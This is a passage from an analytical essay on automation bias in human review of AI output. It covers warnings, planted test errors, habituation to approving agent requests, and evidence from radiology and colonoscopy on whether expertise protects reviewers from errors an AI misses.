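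A company might still prefer sceptical reviewers if a missed error does much more harm than a needless objection. But the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they read the tables. Making a trusting person more sceptical might therefore not give her the sceptics' results.

### Lessons and warnings

Training is meant to produce that change in attitude. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 19 Estonian secondary-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely. Another 17 read only a short general introduction. All 36 then tried eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT that they could accept or reject. Four of the answers were wrong.

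| | After the full text | After the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Right answers rejected | 37% | 19% |

The text took about four minutes to read, and its only statistically significant effect was to make students reject more right answers. The paper's title is a little too strong, because with so few students the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in accepted wrong answers to a 13-point rise.

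Even when students rejected a wrong answer, they usually didn't find the right one. They solved the puzzle in 22 of 69 such cases, or 32%, while guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25%. People can learn from a warning that a machine makes mistakes, but they still need the knowledge to do the work themselves. That knowledge matters even more for errors the critique doesn't mention, because the reviewer has no suspicious claim to start from.

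Other studies have had mixed results on whether warnings help. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text reduced over-reliance, and another by Morrill and Noetel in which five minutes of reading reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that Peters and Scharlau found that encouraging people to distrust an AI's advice on classifying images did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

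Specific warnings may work better than general ones. Chiang and Yin told people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, which gave them an idea of when to doubt it. But the AI-written research questions in the second experiment by Recchia's team were also specific, and they didn't help.

### Planted test errors

Airports test their baggage screeners with fake threats. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* explains that this makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Airports also use the images to measure how many threats each screener catches. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

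*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets improve the search for real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real searches contained a T. In some sessions the researchers added 50 test searches, after which students learned whether there had been a T and where it was. Students then found more of the Ts in the real searches, with almost no false alarms.

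This is better evidence of improved search than there is for the other remedies, because no machine had pointed anything out and the students had to find the targets themselves. The result shows that planted targets can reduce the effect of rarity on search. But because the students had no critique to read, it doesn't show whether planted targets would overcome a reviewer's trust in an AI that has apparently checked the work.

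The benefit also depended on what the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os and improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the test searches. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that the planted targets drew students' attention towards similar items without making them inspect more items in total. If a company plants mainly security flaws, its programmers may therefore get better at spotting security flaws but not rounding mistakes. It would do better to plant the kinds of error its AI is known to miss.

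Planted errors take time too. The students did a fifth more searches, with three seconds of feedback after each added one, and spent about 8% longer on real searches that contained no target. When every added search contained a target, the share of searches with one rose from 10% to 25%. If one code change in a hundred contained an unmentioned error, a company would have to add about 32 faulty changes for every hundred real ones to reach 25%. Fewer might be enough, but the experiment doesn't show how few.

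The planted errors also have to be convincing. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) warns that some false threats look artificial, so screeners might learn to spot fakes rather than real threats. A planted bug could similarly stand out from the code around it. Someone would also have to remove it before the code reached customers.

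### Approving many requests

None of these remedies will help much if people have stopped reading what they approve. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files with little supervision, can ask for permission hundreds of times in one session. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) cites a report that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Software practitioners in the study said they looked more closely at requests that were risky or unexpected.

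*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. They approved 30.1% of those changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

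Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something to criticise. All four of the main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Someone would have to count the faults in the approved code to tell habit from justified trust.

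Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a user who allows an agent to run a setup script also allows everything in it. Reading such a request more carefully wouldn't help, because the request doesn't show the danger. The reports don't include sessions where nothing went wrong, so they can't show how much automatic approval adds to the risk.

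One obvious remedy is to ask reviewers for approval less often. Some practitioners let an agent work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do limited damage, and require approval only for actions outside it. This saves time, but nobody reviews what happens inside the sandbox. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends rotation, along with training and deliberate pauses at important steps. Neither paper tests whether these measures help reviewers catch more errors.

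Airports instead limit how long people work. The European Union allows baggage screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. In a study described in a newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, screeners became worse at detecting planted threats after ten minutes when the workload was high. A company could check for the same decline by mixing a few harmless test requests that look harmful into an agent's real ones, and comparing how many of the test requests its staff approve at the start and end of a session.

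## Are experts better at catching what the critique misses?

Experts are better than beginners at rejecting a machine's false findings, but there is little evidence that expertise helps them when the machine misses something. In one experiment, professional mammogram readers caught 71% of a set of cancers on their own, but only 39% when they worked with an AI that had missed them. In another study, the performance of the most skilled readers seemed to drop the most.

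"Expertise" can mean three things here. The programmer reviewing the online shop's code may know a lot about payment systems, have years of experience reviewing code, or have learned that this particular AI reviewer tends to miss rounding mistakes. Most studies record only years of practice or professional rank, which are easy to count, but neither guarantees knowledge of the subject or of the AI's weaknesses. The developers in the code-review experiment by Tufano's team had 11 years' experience on average, and the teachers who left harsh AI marks too low were grading their own subject.

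### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes and the time spent reading mammograms come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

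| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | nearly 11 years |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the five very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the beginners. The gap was 26 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although five people may not be typical of experienced radiologists.

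*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, describes the very experienced radiologists' accuracy as falling from 82% to 45.5%. But the 82% is for ratings made with correct suggestions, and the 45.5% is for ratings made with wrong ones. Nobody rated the images without suggestions, so the harm done by a wrong suggestion is unknown, though it is probably smaller than the difference between the two figures.

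Suppose that beginners working alone would rate 50% of the images correctly and very experienced radiologists 70%. A wrong suggestion would lower the beginners' score by about 30 points and the very experienced radiologists' score by about 25. The other 30 points of the beginners' apparent fall would come from the help they got from right suggestions. On these invented figures, the experienced radiologists do better mainly because they know more to begin with, and a wrong suggestion misleads them nearly as much as it misleads beginners.

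The experiment also suggests that total years of practice may matter less than practice at the task itself. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports that the beginners averaged 2.8 years of experience and the middle group 5.4. These are presumably years in radiology as a whole, because the middle group had read mammograms for only eight months longer than the beginners. The middle group did hardly better than the beginners when the suggestion was wrong. The very experienced group had far more of both kinds of practice, so the results can't fully separate their effects.

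Confidence may explain part of the difference. The beginners rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at a median of 2. Someone who believes both ratings has good reason to follow the AI. The beginners' mistake was to rate it so highly, since it was right on only 28 of the last 40 images.

### False aneurysms on brain scans

Very experienced radiologists did much better in an experiment on aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the tool had marked something that wasn't an aneurysm, usually a normal loop or branch of a blood vessel. The table shows how often the radiologists rated these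 places as "certainly" free of an aneurysm.

| | Without the AI | With the AI's false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (3 readers) | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced (3 readers) | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced (3 readers) | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false findings also led the inexperienced readers to recommend 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. But the AI helped them find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it.

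Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings by three people, so changing three ratings would move it by ten points. The total can also stay the same when some ratings rise and others fall. The result is decent evidence that the very experienced readers were harder to mislead than the beginners, but it doesn't show that they were immune.

The two experiments' results probably differ mainly because a false aneurysm is easier to check than a wrong category. A neuroradiologist can look at the marked spot and recognise a normal loop of artery. Choosing a BI-RADS category takes more judgment. Even when the screen showed the correct category, the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment chose a different one 18% of the time. The brain scans also suited people with neuroradiology training, since two senior neuroradiologists had agreed on every scan.

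The measurements also differ. Kim's team compared the same readers with and without the AI, whereas the fall in the mammography experiment includes the benefit of correct suggestions. Kim's very experienced readers were specialists with 3 to 10 years of experience in procedures on the brain's blood vessels.

A specialist who recognises a false finding may still act on it. Two of the radiologists told Kim's team they would feel compelled to follow up on the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. One reader added that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI result, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with it.

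Kim's team did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm, but two findings give some reason for concern. The very experienced readers spent 23% less time on each scan with the AI. Many readers also assumed its makers had designed it to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might overlook. But the feedback suggested that very experienced radiologists search more carefully after finding one aneurysm, the opposite of satisfaction of search.

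### Cancers that the machine missed

In the experiment mentioned at the start, ten professional breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI marks. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without the marks to 39% with them, a relative drop of 45%. That is close to the 56% drop among medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell's team, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

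The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at the missed cancers less often and more briefly. This suggests that their search changed, not just how strong the evidence had to be for them to recall a woman. However, the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI mistakes.

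The loss was smaller in the American study of 341 screening mammograms. According to Patient Care Online, radiologists reading without the software found 37.4% of the cancers it had left unmarked. When they read with it, they found 30.1%, about a fifth fewer.

The benefit of a good system can outweigh losses of this size. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, also described by Sánchez, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard procedure, in which two people read each image. If readers had overlooked many more of the cancers that the AI missed, more women should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of these diagnoses was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the trial rules out a large increase. It can't show whether readers got worse at finding what the AI missed, because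 the AI may have pointed out enough other cancers to make up for it.

None of these studies compared more skilled readers with less skilled ones. Povyakalo and colleagues did, in their reanalysis of the R2 ImageChecker trial with 50 readers. They measured skill from each reader's unaided results instead of counting years:

skill = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy women recalled

Someone who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The actual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the tool.

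The original trial had found no significant effect on average, but this average seems to have hidden two opposite effects. The tool had marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers, and the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 when they used it. It had marked only four of the 15 harder cancers, and the six most skilled readers caught 14.5 percentage points fewer of those when they used it, a loss of about two cancers each. Without the tool, these six had caught 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers, so the loss was larger than their whole advantage.

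The analysis doesn't establish that missing marks misled the best readers. When Povyakalo's team examined only the cancers without a correct mark, they found no significant effect. In their regressions, the largest estimated loss was for the most skilled reader on cancers that the tool had marked correctly. Perhaps the best readers became generally less willing to recall women.

Luck may also have played a part. The researchers separated the six best readers from the others after seeing where the effect appeared. They also defined skill by the unaided results, and people with unusually good results in one round tend to do worse in another, with or without a tool. If the six were no better than the others at the harder cancers, luck would account for about 11 of the 14.5 points. Povyakalo's team thought the problem was small because skill scores were not significantly related to the share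 of cancers a reader caught. But that relation only narrowly missed significance, so the finding needs testing in a new trial that chooses the skilled readers in advance.

### Knowing the answer and checking it cheaply

Expertise could protect a reviewer by giving her knowledge that doesn't depend on the critique, or by making the critique easier to check. Someone who has worked on payment systems knows that currency conversions often contain rounding mistakes, and she may look for them whatever the AI wrote. This kind of knowledge also seems to have produced much of the gain in the experiment by Bowman's team.

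Cheap checking helps when the critique makes a claim. Let e be the chance that an objection is false, L the cost of accepting a false one and t the cost of checking it. Checking is worthwhile if

e·L > t

Suppose one objection in ten is false, and accepting a false one wastes an hour of work. A check is then worth up to six minutes. A senior programmer who can trace the input to a database query in three minutes should check the objection. A newcomer who needs 20 minutes should accept it, even if both trust the AI equally.

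When the critique doesn't mention an error, the reviewer has no claim to check and has to search the whole change. Suppose one change in 50 contains such an error, a full search takes 40 minutes, and she would find half of the errors. She would spend about 67 hours for each error she found. An expert who searches twice as fast would spend about 33 hours, which may still seem too much to a busy reviewer. This could be why the very experienced radiologists resisted false aneurysm marks, which take seconds to check, while professional mammogram readers overlooked unmarked cancers, which they could find only by a full search.

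Sánchez uses the effort of checking to explain a different pattern. In large trials, AI has helped doctors find cancers and polyps, which they can check quickly by looking at the place it marks. It has helped them less with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has varied the effort of checking while keeping everything else the same.

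### When the machine knows more than the expert

An expert's own knowledge adds less to a review as the critic catches more of the errors she would have found. In the invented example with 100 errors, unaided reviewers caught 42. Suppose a better critic mentions 90 errors, including all but two of those 42. An expert who searches as carefully as ever can then add only those two. If reading the critique makes her less careful, she will miss at most two errors that she would otherwise have added.

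This doesn't have to happen if the machine fails on cases that people find easy. But the mammography tool mostly missed cancers that readers also found hard, and Povyakalo and colleagues call this overlap a weakness in a decision aid.

Expertise can also make people reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on difficult written cases with either the usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh's team suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or may not have known how to question the model well. The trial didn't test either explanation.

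Physicians in the later trial by Everett's team gained more from an AI designed to compare its reasoning with theirs. So physicians can benefit from a model that outperforms them if it presents its advice well. But in both trials physicians did worse than the model alone, and neither trial measured how often they caught its mistakes.

A reviewer who can't find an error herself can sometimes still confirm one. A programmer might never have noticed that the checkout page crashes when the basket is empty, but once a critique mentions it, she can empty the basket and check. She can therefore usefully judge a critic more capable than she is, as long as it mentions the problem. To catch the errors it leaves out, she would need to know where it tends to fail.

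### Learning a machine's faults

General training in AI doesn't seem to provide that knowledge. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the rest could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

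Physicians who were offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). Physicians in the first group also chose the right top diagnosis less often (76.1% against 90.5%). The scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about 28 points.

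Reading the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The loss among those who did may therefore be larger than the average across all participants.

The trial shows that these physicians were still susceptible to automation bias after the course, but Sánchez points out that it can't show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group. The trial also had no group without AI. Like the mammography experiment, it compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the 14-point difference comes from correct recommendations helping the second group.

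The course covered language models in general, not the mistakes one system makes on one kind of case. A warning about a particular system may not be enough either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even when they had heard that the system was unreliable. The same review describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases, where an expert would most need to know the machine's limits.

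Sánchez describes a case in which people used a system every day without recognising how badly it performed. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

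Staff see one patient at a time, so they can't easily estimate how often a system fails. Missed cases are especially hard to learn from. Doctors can discover a false alert by investigating it, but when the system misses a case, they may not find out until much later, if ever. A programmer has the same problem unless someone traces later faults back to the AI's reviews and tells her.

### Losing skill through use

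Using a machine for a long time might also weaken the expert's own ability. The main evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths, but their doctors still did some examinations without it.

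The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations before and 22.4% after. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors.

Such a large change among experienced doctors in so short a time is reason for both concern and caution. The researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed after its introduction, for instance if doctors used the AI for those most likely to have adenomas. Other changes over time, including seasonal ones, could also have contributed. Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have come to expect marks on the screen and searched less actively without them, rather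 than lost any skill. They might be able to reverse that habit.

The AI can still be worth using. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used a system of this kind, compared with 40.4% when they did not. A decline in unaided skill would matter most when the system is unavailable or misses a growth that the doctor then has to find alone.

A decline in unaided skill would also make it harder to measure how much a critique reduces detection of the errors it doesn't mention. Suppose reviewers found 30% of these errors unaided and 15% with the critique, a harm of 15 points. If months of using the AI lowered their unaided rate by a fifth, to 24%, and they still found 15% with the critique, an experimenter would then measure a harm of only 9 points. To avoid this, the experimenter would need to test people before they start using the AI or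 compare them with similar people who have never used it.
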